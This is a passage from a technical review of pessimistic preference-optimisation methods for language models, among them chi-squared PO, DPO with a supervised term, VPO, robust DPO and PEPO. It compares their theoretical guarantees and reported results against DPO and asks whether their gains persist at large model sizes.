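Developers could therefore apply the penalty to a finished DPO model without retraining it, which would be attractive for a very large model. But ordinary preference datasets have too few answers and comparisons per prompt for this to work. With two answers and one comparison between them, both answers have the same κ, so the penalty cancels. The formula also requires a connected network, and the other answers that the model might write have no links.

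In a simulated grid world, where the same choices recur, so counting works, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. For the language-model test, which used Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the counts with a score based on how clearly the DPO model separated the two answers. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 0.58 (95% confidence interval about 0.48 to 0.67). Only the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers grew, from 21.97 to 23.05. A larger gap does not show that the answers improved, since DPO's gaps also grow while it overoptimises.

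### The methods compared

Of these methods, only PEPO has a reported gain over DPO in models with more than 9 billion parameters, and the largest model it was tested on had well under 70 billion.

| Method | Source of uncertainty | Largest model tested | Reported gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-penalised DPO (Houliston and colleagues) | Spread of five GPT-2 reward models | 355 million | 0.100 in mean reward, as scored by the same five models |
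| Robust DPO (Ahmed and colleagues) | Comparison counts; for language models, the DPO model's own preference gap | 0.5 billion | None in preference accuracy |
| UAPO (Wang and colleagues) | Learned threshold for each prompt | 9 billion | 0 to 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2; −2.3 to 0.4 on Arena-Hard |
| Reward-model distillation (Fisch and colleagues) | A family of reward models | – | Little or none on unbiased data; significant on biased data |
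| PEPO (Barla and colleagues) | Disagreement among two to four policies | 34 billion | Higher win rates late in training, shown as curves |

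## Methods that build caution into the loss

PEPO needs several models to generate each answer. Other methods train a single policy and put the caution into the loss, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than one trained with DPO. That would suit very large models, but so far the evidence comes from small ones. The experiments in the papers that introduced the four main methods used models of 0.8 to 13 billion parameters, and most of the gains were small when DPO had good settings.

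These methods also avoid estimating uncertainty. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, argue that confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct for neural networks, and harder still for language models. A standard formula gives an interval for each reward when the reward model is linear with a few dozen features, but there is no such formula for a network with billions of weights, because many settings of the weights fit the comparisons equally well and give different rewards to other responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, object on similar grounds to earlier theoretical methods, which either subtract an uncertainty penalty or search a confidence region for the worst reward model. Nobody can do either exactly for a language model.

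### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Let u be the probability ratio π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), so that DPO's implicit reward is β log u. In chi-squared preference optimisation (χ²PO), Huang and colleagues replace log u with u + log u:

loss = −log σ( β(u⁺ + log u⁺) − β(u⁻ + log u⁻) )

Here u⁺ belongs to the chosen answer and u⁻ to the rejected one. They also clip the gap inside σ to a fixed range. The extra term matters only for answers that have become more probable:

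| Ratio u | log u (DPO) | u + log u (χ²PO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 104.6 |

χ²PO is cautious because its implicit reward rises faster than DPO's as an answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. The preference data determine how large the reward gap between two answers should be, and χ²PO reaches that gap with a much smaller change in probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and the data imply that one answer's reward is 1 higher than that of an answer whose probability has not changed. DPO has to make the better answer about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model, while χ²PO has to make it only 8.8 times as probable.

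The new term arises because Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of u over the policy's own answers, while KL is the average of log u. They keep the KL divergence only because the chi-squared penalty alone can make a probability exactly zero, which breaks the derivation.

The average of u is a rough measure of how little the data reveal about a policy's answers. Suppose the reference model wrote 10,000 answers to one prompt for the dataset, and the policy now always gives one particular answer:

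| Reference probability of that answer | Expected copies in the data | KL divergence | Average u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

From the first row to the last, the evidence almost disappears, but the KL divergence only triples. The average of u grows in step with the loss of evidence. Huang and colleagues prove that the error of the learned reward on a policy's answers grows no faster than the square root of this average. A penalty proportional to the average itself is therefore at least as large as the error, apart from a constant, which is why χ²PO counts as pessimistic.

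The argument assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. Other models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, so a high u there means that the policy has moved far from its reference model, not necessarily that data is scarce.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four answers, two of which are rare and do not appear in the dataset. The data cannot show which of the rare answers is good, and the learner guesses wrong. With β = 0.1, the resulting policies are:

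| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO | χ²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 1.6% |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both policies use the same wrong reward estimates, but DPO ends up far below the reference model and χ²PO slightly above it. Raising β to 0.5 brings DPO up to about 0.33. Huang and colleagues show that as the dataset grows and the unseen answers become rarer, DPO falls further behind χ²PO even if each method uses its best β.

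In a real language model the protection is less direct. In the earlier worked example of DPO training, both answers lost probability. Their ratios are well below 1, so the new term is nearly zero, and χ²PO raises the gap inside σ only from 1.50 to 1.51. The loss therefore barely reflects the probability that has leaked to answers outside the dataset. The theory rules out large leaks by assuming that the rewards implied by the policy stay within a fixed range for every possible answer, but the clipping in the loss acts only on answers in the dataset.

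χ²PO does change the course of training. In DPO, the gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's down. In χ²PO these pushes are proportional to 1 + u⁺ and 1 + u⁻. If the chosen answer has become three times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, they stand at 4 to 1.1, so training concentrates on raising good answers. The advantage disappears if the chosen answer's probability falls early on.

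### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They started from a version of Pythia with 1 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on summaries, and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline. The win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds, were:

| β | Passes through the data | χ²PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
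| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setup for DPO. Both methods do best there, and they are level. This experiment therefore found no gain over well-tuned DPO that is distinguishable from noise. The advantage of χ²PO is that it tolerates bad settings. With too small a β and too many passes over the data, DPO almost never wins, while χ²PO drops only about five points.

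Part of the difference at equal β arises because β is scaled differently in the two methods. When u is close to 1, the chi-squared and KL penalties are almost equal, so χ²PO starts out like DPO with β doubled. Huang and colleagues found that χ²PO stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β. The table has no DPO run at β = 0.1, which would be a fairer match for the first three rows. But doubling β cannot explain the last row. Even with a β ten times as large, DPO scored 38.0 after four passes, compared with 51.6 for χ²PO.

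This tolerance could be useful at very large sizes, where developers can afford few trial runs. But it wouldn't count as a persistent gain if a modest search found equally good settings for DPO. The later χ²PO runs by Barla and colleagues don't settle the matter, because their best scores don't include any for plain DPO.

### DPO with a supervised term

Liu and colleagues derive a simpler loss from a more elaborate starting point. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks a reward model to make it look bad, but who is penalised if that model explains the recorded preferences poorly. The penalty for misrepresenting those preferences is large where there are many comparisons, but where there are none the adversary can assign low rewards without penalty, so a policy that relies on unfamiliar answers scores badly.

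1. Choose the policy with the best score against its worst reward model. The score is η · (average reward of the policy − average reward of a baseline − β · KL) + the loss of the reward model on the preference data. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.
2. Swap the order, so that the adversary moves first and the policy responds. A minimax theorem allows this if the family of reward models satisfies a convexity condition, roughly that it contains mixtures of its members.
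3. The best response to a known reward model is the formula from step 1 of the DPO derivation. Put it in, and rewrite the reward in terms of the policy as DPO does. The first part of the score shrinks to −ηβ log π(baseline answer), plus a constant.

With the chosen answers as the baseline, the result is

loss = DPO loss − ηβ log π(y⁺|x)

The second term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). Cen and colleagues also mention Iterative RPO (iterative reasoning preference optimization), which likewise adds a supervised term to DPO but is designed for reasoning tasks, and "robust preference optimization" would also shorten to RPO. Huang and colleagues use the name DPO+SFT, which avoids the confusion.

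Liu and colleagues explain the effect using an example with three possible answers, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beat b. The DPO loss is minimised whenever b has probability 0, whatever the probability of a. A policy that gives a and c 50% each is therefore optimal, even if c is terrible. With the supervised term, the only optimal policy gives a all the probability.

The supervised term matters most late in training. With β = 0.1 and a total weight of 0.005 on the supervised term, DPO's gradient on each log-probability starts with a magnitude of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times that of the supervised term. DPO's gradient shrinks as the reward gap grows, and drops below 0.005 once the gap passes 2.9. The supervised gradient stays constant, so it becomes the larger of the two at about the stage when the model has little left to learn from the pair through DPO.

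Liu and colleagues tested the method on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model on a smaller mixture of preference data. They used the same settings for DPO and DPO+SFT apart from η, which they chose on held-out data.

| Test | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: DPO+SFT | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
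| MT-Bench, conversation (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | – | – | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions (%) | – | – | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP, short programs (%) | – | – | 54.2 | 54.2 |

DPO+SFT is ahead or level on all but one line, but most of the margins are small. The direct comparisons use only 150 prompts each, so chance alone moves a win rate by about 4 points, and the training configurations list only one random seed. On the mathematics test, GSM8K, DPO left the starting model's score unchanged at 45.4%, while DPO+SFT raised it by 4.5 points. The gain is 2.6 points when measured against the officially released Zephyr model, which its developers trained with DPO from the same kind of starting model and which scored 47.3%. For the last three tests, Liu and colleagues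 used a different version of the loss, which averages the supervised term over the answer's tokens and gives it a weight of 0.2.

Huang and colleagues object to step 2 of the derivation because they consider the convexity condition unrealistic for language models. They show that without it DPO+SFT can overoptimise just as DPO does. In their four-answer example, the learner can choose between only two reward models, which differ on the two rare answers. Both lead to policies that give the common answers exactly the same probabilities, and the dataset contains only common answers, so the supervised term is the same for both policies. A mixture of the two reward models would be safer, but the learner can't choose one. This undermines the guarantee more than the practical case for the loss, which can still help whenever the chosen answers are losing probability.

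The supervised term pulls the policy towards the chosen answers even when they are no better than the policy's own. A small model can usually learn from GPT-4's answers, but a model that already writes better answers than those in its dataset would need a very small weight on this term or a better dataset.

### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Cen and colleagues reached almost the same loss at about the same time, by penalising reward models that promise too much. For any reward model r, let J*(r) be the highest value of "average reward − β · KL" that a policy could achieve if r were correct. Their method, VPO, fits the reward model by minimising

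loss on the preference data + α · J*(r)

If two reward models explain the data equally well, the pessimistic, offline version of VPO favours the one with the lower best achievable value, J*(r). When new comparisons can be collected during training, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of this term to −α · J*(r), which favours reward models with a higher J*(r) and so encourages the policy to explore.

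J*(r) is ambiguous as it stands, because adding a constant to every reward raises it without changing any preference. Cen and colleagues remove the ambiguity by choosing a set of calibration answers and fixing their average reward at zero. J*(r) then equals −β times the average of log(π/π₀) over the calibration answers, and the offline loss becomes

loss = DPO loss − αβ · average of log(π/π₀) over the calibration answers

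The calibration answers determine what the policy is held close to. If they are the chosen answers, the objective is DPO+SFT. If they come from the reference model, the extra term is a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), which Fisch and colleagues use in their distillation method.

Cen and colleagues tested VPO offline on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They built 3,357 preference pairs from 1,119 training questions by matching the correct choice with each wrong one. They trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with Flan-T5-XL, which has about 3 billion. They compared VPO with DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. DPO's accuracy declined over 3,000 training steps, while VPO's held up.

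These results appear only as curves, so the size of any gain has to be estimated from the scales of the plots. Accuracy ranges over about 30 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and only about 6 for the 13-billion-parameter one, so VPO gained at most a few points at 13 billion. The gain at 7 billion could have been much larger, though the lowest accuracies there may belong to IPO or to the first few hundred training steps. Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend.

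The task is also an unusual test of pessimism. Each answer is a single letter, so the policy can hardly drift into unfamiliar text. The calibration answers were the correct letters, so the extra term trained the policy directly on them. A run with that term alone would show whether the preference pairs contributed anything.

Cen and colleagues also report AlpacaEval 2 scores for a 7-billion-parameter model, where VPO's best round reached 22.53% and DPO's 22.19%. This experiment used the online version of VPO, which reverses the sign to encourage optimism, so it doesn't test whether pessimism helps.

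### Noisy labels: conservative and robust DPO

Conservative DPO and robust DPO address a different problem, which is that some labels are wrong. Both assume that each label has been flipped with a known probability ε, and both combine the DPO loss for the recorded label with the DPO loss for the opposite label:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) + ε · loss(opposite label)

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) − ε · loss(opposite label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

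The formulas differ mainly in one sign, but they have opposite effects on a single pair. With ε = 0.1, the strength with which each loss widens the implicit reward gap is:

| Current gap | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

Conservative DPO widens the reward gap between two responses only until it reaches 2.2, where the policy's implied confidence in the label is 90%, and narrows any larger gap. This limits one cause of overoptimisation, which is that DPO keeps widening the gap indefinitely when a pair has only one label. Robust DPO pushes to widen the gap more strongly than DPO at every gap size, and never stops. Its correction works on average because wrong labels on similar pairs push equally hard in the opposite direction and cancel out. Without similar pairs, this cancellation doesn't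 happen, and robust DPO could make overoptimisation worse.

Neither loss is pessimistic about missing data. Each applies the same ε to every pair, however many comparisons support it, and has no term for answers outside the dataset. A pessimistic penalty also shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the flip rate does not depend on the size of the dataset.

More data can still reduce the harm that wrong labels do. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study labels that flip at random and labels that are uncertain because the two answers are close in quality. They prove that if good and bad examples are well separated in the model's internal representation and the dataset is large enough, the trained model ranks new pairs almost perfectly even with a substantial share of labels flipped. If the examples are poorly separated, it needs far more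 data. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, how quickly accuracy fell as they flipped more labels also depended on the data. If larger models separate good answers from bad ones more cleanly, corrections for random noise would help them less. However, a model that ranks pairs correctly may still give poor answers.

### Square χPO

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, combine protection against wrong labels with the pessimism of χ²PO. They keep the u + log u term but replace the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

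loss = (1 − p)², where p = σ(χ²PO reward gap) is the predicted probability of the recorded label

The squared loss can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If an annotator clicked on the wrong answer and the policy ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 5, the logarithmic loss is 5.0 and the pair's gradient weight is 0.99, close to the maximum. The squared loss is 0.99 and the weight is 0.01, so the label has almost no effect on the policy. The drawback is that a correct label has just as little effect when the policy is confidently wrong.

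Zhou and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with 1,697 pairs of financial advice written by GPT-4o. The chosen answer in each pair was the less risky one. They flipped labels at random, as a way of protecting annotators' privacy, and also corrupted some of them. The order of these steps affects the total, and their settings imply that about 40% of labels were wrong in one version and 44% in the other. The win rates against the model before preference training, with Llama 3 70B as judge, were:

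| Labels wrong | χ²PO | Square χPO |
|---|---|---|
| About 40% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| About 44% | 59.8% | 60.0% |

The reported standard deviations over five seeds are 0.02 to 0.05. These must be fractions, not percentage points, because the test set has about 170 prompts and a single answer moves the win rate by 0.6 points. The standard deviations are therefore 2 to 5 points, and the lead of 2.8 points is about one standard error. The comparison also leaves out DPO, so it doesn't measure the gain over the standard method, even at this model size.

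## Why the gains might last and why they might fade

The gains might last because a set of comparisons leaves almost every possible answer unseen, whatever the size of the model trained on it, and pessimistic methods provably tolerate such gaps. They might fade because other proofs show that a KL penalty is enough without any pessimism, and these proofs apply best to models that start out strong, as very large ones usually do. None of these results directly involves the number of parameters, so using them to predict what happens at 70 billion parameters requires added assumptions about what changes with size.

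### Gaps in the data do not depend on the model

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^1410 possible answers of 300 tokens. A dataset of a million pairs contains at most two million of them. A bigger model changes neither number, which is the simplest argument that pessimism will remain useful.

Theorists measure the gaps with a concentrability coefficient, also called a coverage coefficient. For one prompt it is

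C(π) = sum over all answers of π(answer)² / π_data(answer)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. With several prompts, one takes the average. This is the average of u from the discussion of χ²PO, with π_data in place of the reference model. Barla and colleagues use an example with three answers, in which the second is the best:

| Policy | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|
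| Always the first answer | 1 / 0.04 | 25 |
| Always the second answer | 1 / 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Always the third answer | 1 / 0.03 | 33.3 |
| The data distribution itself | 0.04 + 0.93 + 0.03 | 1 |

The single-policy coefficient is the value of C for the policy one hopes to match, here 1.08. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value of C for any policy, here 33.3. In the standard bounds, the loss of reward grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of comparisons. All else equal, a method whose guarantee depends on the all-policy coefficient therefore needs 31 times as many comparisons for the same bound. The whole difference comes from rare answers that nobody wants the policy to give. A method that uses its reward estimates without penalising uncertainty needs enough comparisons to show that those answers are bad, while a pessimistic method can avoid them without that evidence.

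For long texts, even the single-policy coefficient can be extremely large. If an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the data distribution, a policy that always gives that answer has a C of about 2 × 10^17. The coefficient is small only for policies that spread their probability over many answers. A policy that samples at random from the best tenth of answers in the data distribution has a C of 10, and sampling from the best half gives a C of 2. So a single-policy guarantee means, roughly, that training will come close to the better answers that the dataset's sources gave reasonably often.

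### The guarantees compared

Huang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for χ²PO, Liu and colleagues for DPO+SFT, and Barla and colleagues for PEPO. In the table, R is the range of possible rewards, and the last three rows show how fast the required number of comparisons grows.

| | χ²PO | DPO+SFT | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any, if it can represent the best policy | Reward models that satisfy a convexity condition | A table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer |
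| Source of the dataset's answers | The reference model | Any that covers a chosen baseline policy | Any |
| Growth with C | C if β is tuned to C, otherwise C² | C² | C |
| Growth with R | e^(4R) | about e^(4R) | e^R |
| Growth with the size of the problem | Logarithm of the number of policies | Logarithm of the number of reward models | Number of prompts × (number of answers)² |

Barla and colleagues give a less favourable figure for DPO+SFT, C⁴, which seems harsh because they treat its coverage coefficient as equal to theirs, although Liu and colleagues define coverage differently. If both answers in each pair come independently from π_data and the chosen answers serve as the baseline, Liu and colleagues' coefficient is at most √(2C), and the requirement grows only with C². Barla and colleagues also argue that DPO+SFT loses its guarantee on UltraFeedback, where the answers come from other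 models. This also seems harsh, since the dataset always covers its own chosen answers.

Even so, none of the three theorems covers an actual language model trained on UltraFeedback. The theorem for χ²PO requires answers written by the reference model, the one for DPO+SFT requires a convexity condition that neural networks are unlikely to meet, and the one for PEPO assumes that answers are unrelated to each other. Barla and colleagues say the most important open question their work raises is how to get a guarantee for general models and unknown data sources. All three proofs also assume Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which can be circular.

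Model size enters the first two theorems only through the logarithm of the number of policies or reward models. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is 89 billion. With the roughly 160,000 comparisons in Anthropic-HH, the bound on the loss is hundreds of times the whole range of rewards, so it rules out no possible loss. At 70 billion parameters, the logarithm is almost nine times as large. The theorems also assume that the model can represent the best policy, which is more likely for a larger model. We cannot infer from either effect how the gain changes with model size, because the same logarithm appears in the corresponding bounds for methods without pessimism.

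PEPO's theorem depends on the square of the number of possible answers, and there are 10^1410 possible answers of 300 tokens. Its formula for the ensemble size is 3.5 × log(prompts × answers² / δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Barla and colleagues ran a simulation with one prompt and 20 answers, for which the formula gives 32 members if δ is 5%. PEPO found the best answer in all five runs at every ensemble size they tried, but it did best with three members, and larger ensembles learned more slowly. The theorem explains why taking the minimum across an ensemble can protect a policy, but it is a poor guide to how much protection a real model needs.

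### When the data come from another source

Barla and colleagues used the three-answer example to test how much the data source matters. Each answer's reward varies at random, with averages of 1, 1.5 and 1, and the rewards of the two worse answers vary more than that of the best one.

In the first test, the reference model gave the answers the same probabilities as the data, 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. χ²PO and PEPO did better than DPO, which sometimes overestimated one of the rare answers and chose it.

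In the second test, the data stayed the same but the reference model gave 99.95% of its probability to the third answer and 0.025% to each of the others. This time χ²PO also failed, because it measures uncertainty by distance from the reference model. It therefore assigned high uncertainty to the best answer, although 93% of the answers in the dataset were copies of it. PEPO compares policies trained on separate parts of the data, and these agreed about the best answer because it appeared many times in each part. PEPO chose the best answer once the dataset was large enough.

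More data would not have prevented χ²PO's failure in this test, where β = 0.001. The best answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the third answer's. Even with exact average rewards, that gap would raise the best answer's probability by a factor of about 495, from 0.025% to only 12%, and nearly all the rest would stay with the third answer. With a β one eighth as large, χ²PO would give the best answer more than 99%. Part of the failure therefore comes from a fixed β that is too large for such a poor reference model, and tuning β might avoid it.

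Barla and colleagues also tried a version without the KL penalty, in which the chi-squared penalty had a weight of 40. That weight would keep any policy almost identical to its reference model, even if the rewards were known perfectly, so this version is not a fair test of the idea.

The experiment suggests that the case for PEPO over χ²PO depends on where a developer gets the training answers. Small models often learn from answers by stronger models. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use, so they may have their own model write the answers, which restores the conditions for χ²PO's guarantee. Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's lead to narrow in that case. If developers instead reuse old datasets written by weaker models, the mismatch between the answers and the model being trained remains.

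### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner does not need pessimism if the objective includes a KL penalty. Their learner fits a reward model to the comparisons, then adopts the best policy for that model under the penalty. They call this greedy because it uses the reward estimates without adjustment. DPO is greedy in this sense because, with exact optimisation, it gives the same policy. In their paper, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the parameter η is 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

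The proof has three main steps:

1. The best policy for any reward model is π₀(y|x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x). Since r lies between 0 and 1, both the exponential and Z(x) lie between 1 and e^η. No answer can therefore become more than e^η times as probable as it was under the reference model, or less than e^(−η) times.
2. If the reward estimates are slightly wrong, the policy ends up slightly away from the best one. The objective is flat at its maximum, like the top of a hill, so a small displacement costs very little. Wu and colleagues bound the cost by η times the average squared error of the rewards.
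3. That average is over answers from a policy near the best one. Step 1 limits how much more often such a policy gives any answer than the reference model does. If the data cover the reference model's answers, the error measured on the data therefore also limits the error that matters.

Squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many comparisons reduce the bound on the loss by a factor of ten. In the guarantees for χ²PO and DPO+SFT, the same improvement takes a hundred times as many. The number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues' offline theorem requires is

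6η · e^(2η+1) · C₀ · log(N/δ) / ε

where N is the number of candidate reward models, ε is the accepted loss, and C₀ measures how well the data cover the reference model's answers. C₀ is 1 if the reference model wrote them. The weakness lies in the exponential factor. For 1,000 reward models, a loss of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the requirement is:

| η | β | Largest possible probability ratio (e^η) | Comparisons required |
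|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 180 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 8 trillion |

The theorem is an argument against pessimism when the penalty is strong, but it doesn't matter in practice at β = 0.1. Barla and colleagues used η = 1,000 in their test with mismatched data, so their result does not conflict with the theorem.

Huang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same ratio. They consider a limit of 22,000 at β = 0.1 far too loose, because a policy can then concentrate on answers the data barely cover, and their chi-squared penalty lowers it to about 10. They also measure success differently. Wu and colleagues measure the loss in the objective that includes the KL penalty, so a policy loses nothing by staying as close to its reference model as the penalty demands. Huang and colleagues count only reward, so a policy can also fail by staying too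 close. With η = 1, if excellent answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, a policy that starts with 1% excellent answers can reach only 2.7%. A greedy learner finds that policy quickly, but the policy still rarely gives excellent answers.

Wu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether pessimism helps, because they included no pessimistic method and no offline test. The researchers simulated six possible actions with η = 1 and collected new comparisons during training. They compared greedy learning with optimistic methods, which are usual when a learner can explore. Greedy learning improved at about the same rate, with a slightly higher total loss.

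### Why a stronger model might need less protection

Wu and colleagues' theorem supports an argument about model size, though they don't discuss it themselves. A very large model already gives good answers more often than a smaller one, so preference training has less to change and the KL penalty can be stronger. Suppose again that excellent answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, and that we want a policy that gives excellent answers 90% of the time.

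| Excellent answers before training | η needed | Exponential factor in the theorem | C of a policy that gives only excellent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8 | 2.2 million | 100 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 18,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 220 | 2 |

The amount of data greedy learning needs falls by a factor of more than 10,000 from the first row to the last. Pessimistic methods also need less data, but the drop is much smaller because their requirement grows only with C or its square. If larger models do start lower in this table, the advantage of pessimism should shrink with model size.

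The weak point in this argument is that developers want stronger models to solve harder problems, on which good answers are still rare. For those prompts, the first row may describe a large model as well as it once described a small one on easier prompts.

The gains might also last because reward models generalise from the answers in the dataset to unseen ones, so counting unseen answers can exaggerate the gaps in the data. Liu and colleagues' coverage coefficient accounts for this. It is the ratio of a reward model's average error on the target policy's answers to its typical error on the dataset, taken for the candidate reward model that makes this ratio largest. For example, suppose reward depends on a single feature, such as how directly an answer addresses the question, and only the weight of that feature is unknown. If pairs in the dataset typically differ by 1 on this feature, and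 the target policy's answers differ from the baseline's by 3, the coefficient is 3, even if none of the target policy's answers appear in the dataset.

A large pretrained model might come closer to this ideal. If pretraining has taught it which features make answers good, a modest number of comparisons could show how much each feature matters, and the quality of unseen answers would no longer be very uncertain. But a model can also generalise wrongly, for example by learning that longer answers are better and applying this to answers far longer than any in the data. The theory doesn't show which happens more often as models grow.

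### Learning only which answer is best

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even Wu and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than it needs to be, because recovering the full set of probabilities is harder than learning which answer is best. Kang's measure, temperature-zero regret, is the gap in true reward between the best answer and the one the fitted reward model ranks highest, so errors in ranking the other answers do not affect it.

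By this measure, the expected loss from offline greedy learning is at most proportional to e^(−cn), so it shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The proof assumes that the reference model generated the answers, that one of the candidate reward models is correct, and that under every candidate the best answer leads the next best by some minimum margin. In Kang's simulation with six answers and up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 88% of the variation in the loss on a logarithmic scale, while a curve proportional to 1/n explained 66%. Kang had searched for a problem with a clear winner and used the 47th candidate problem.

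The exponential bound falls quickly only if c is not tiny, and for language models it could be. The size of c depends on how much worse a reward model that ranks the wrong answer highest fits the comparisons. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the difference in average loss is 0.1, 1/c is about 93,000, so the bound falls by a factor of 2.7 with every 93,000 comparisons. Suppose instead that two candidate reward models disagree only about one answer, which the reference model gives once in a million times. At most about two comparisons in a million involve that answer, so the difference in average loss is at most about 0.000003, and 1/c is at least about 100 trillion. The problem of unseen answers therefore remains, because they can make c extremely small. Again, a model that generalises well could avoid this, because candidates that disagree about a rare answer would usually disagree about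 common ones too.

Kang's result is most relevant to developers who generate several answers and use a reward model to pick one, because ranking answers is different from producing them. A policy trained with DPO normally samples its answers, and nobody can search every possible answer for the one with the highest reward.

### The cost of excess caution

Pessimism has a price when the reward estimates are right. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the price is a term equal to β times C, which is the reward that χ²PO may give up by staying too close to its reference model. Suppose β = 0.1, excellent answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, and training has learned these rewards exactly. The share of excellent answers would be:

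| Before training | After DPO | After χ²PO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 72% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.0009% |

With the same numbers, if the estimates are wrong and the supposedly excellent answers are terrible, DPO raises the share of these answers from 1% to 99.6%, while χ²PO raises it only to 8.7%. A cautious method limits how far the policy can move towards unusual answers, whether they are good or bad. A smaller β lets χ²PO make more use of correct estimates but weakens this protection. The better a model's reward estimates are, the more often caution holds the policy back without preventing a mistake. This is the most direct reason to expect the gains to fade, or even turn negative, if larger models make better estimates.

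Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, think that even DPO is too conservative, because the KL penalty ties the policy to the probabilities of mediocre answers in the data. Their alternative, which they use to fine-tune models to reply to online customer reviews, keeps the policy to the kinds of answer the data support but lets it choose freely among them. Their complete method improved on the best rival by 17.0% on one automatic measure, and human judges preferred its replies 71.8% of the time. However, the method also gives the model extra facts about each case, builds preference pairs in a new way and orders them from easy to hard, so these figures don't show how much the looser constraint contributed.

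This can be true even if Huang and colleagues are right that the KL penalty is too weak. A large β stops a policy from concentrating on good answers that the data cover well, while a small β lets it concentrate on answers for which there is no evidence. A constraint based on how well the data support each answer could avoid both problems, if researchers can measure that support for text.

Barla and colleagues say that PEPO, too, can be overly conservative in practice when it takes the minimum over the ensemble. Their relaxed version worked better with η = 0.1, which is close to a plain average. (This η sets the strength of PEPO's pessimism and is unrelated to the one above.) The proof for the relaxed version requires η = √(L − 1), or about 1.4 for an ensemble of three, so it does not cover η = 0.1.

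### Where the two views part

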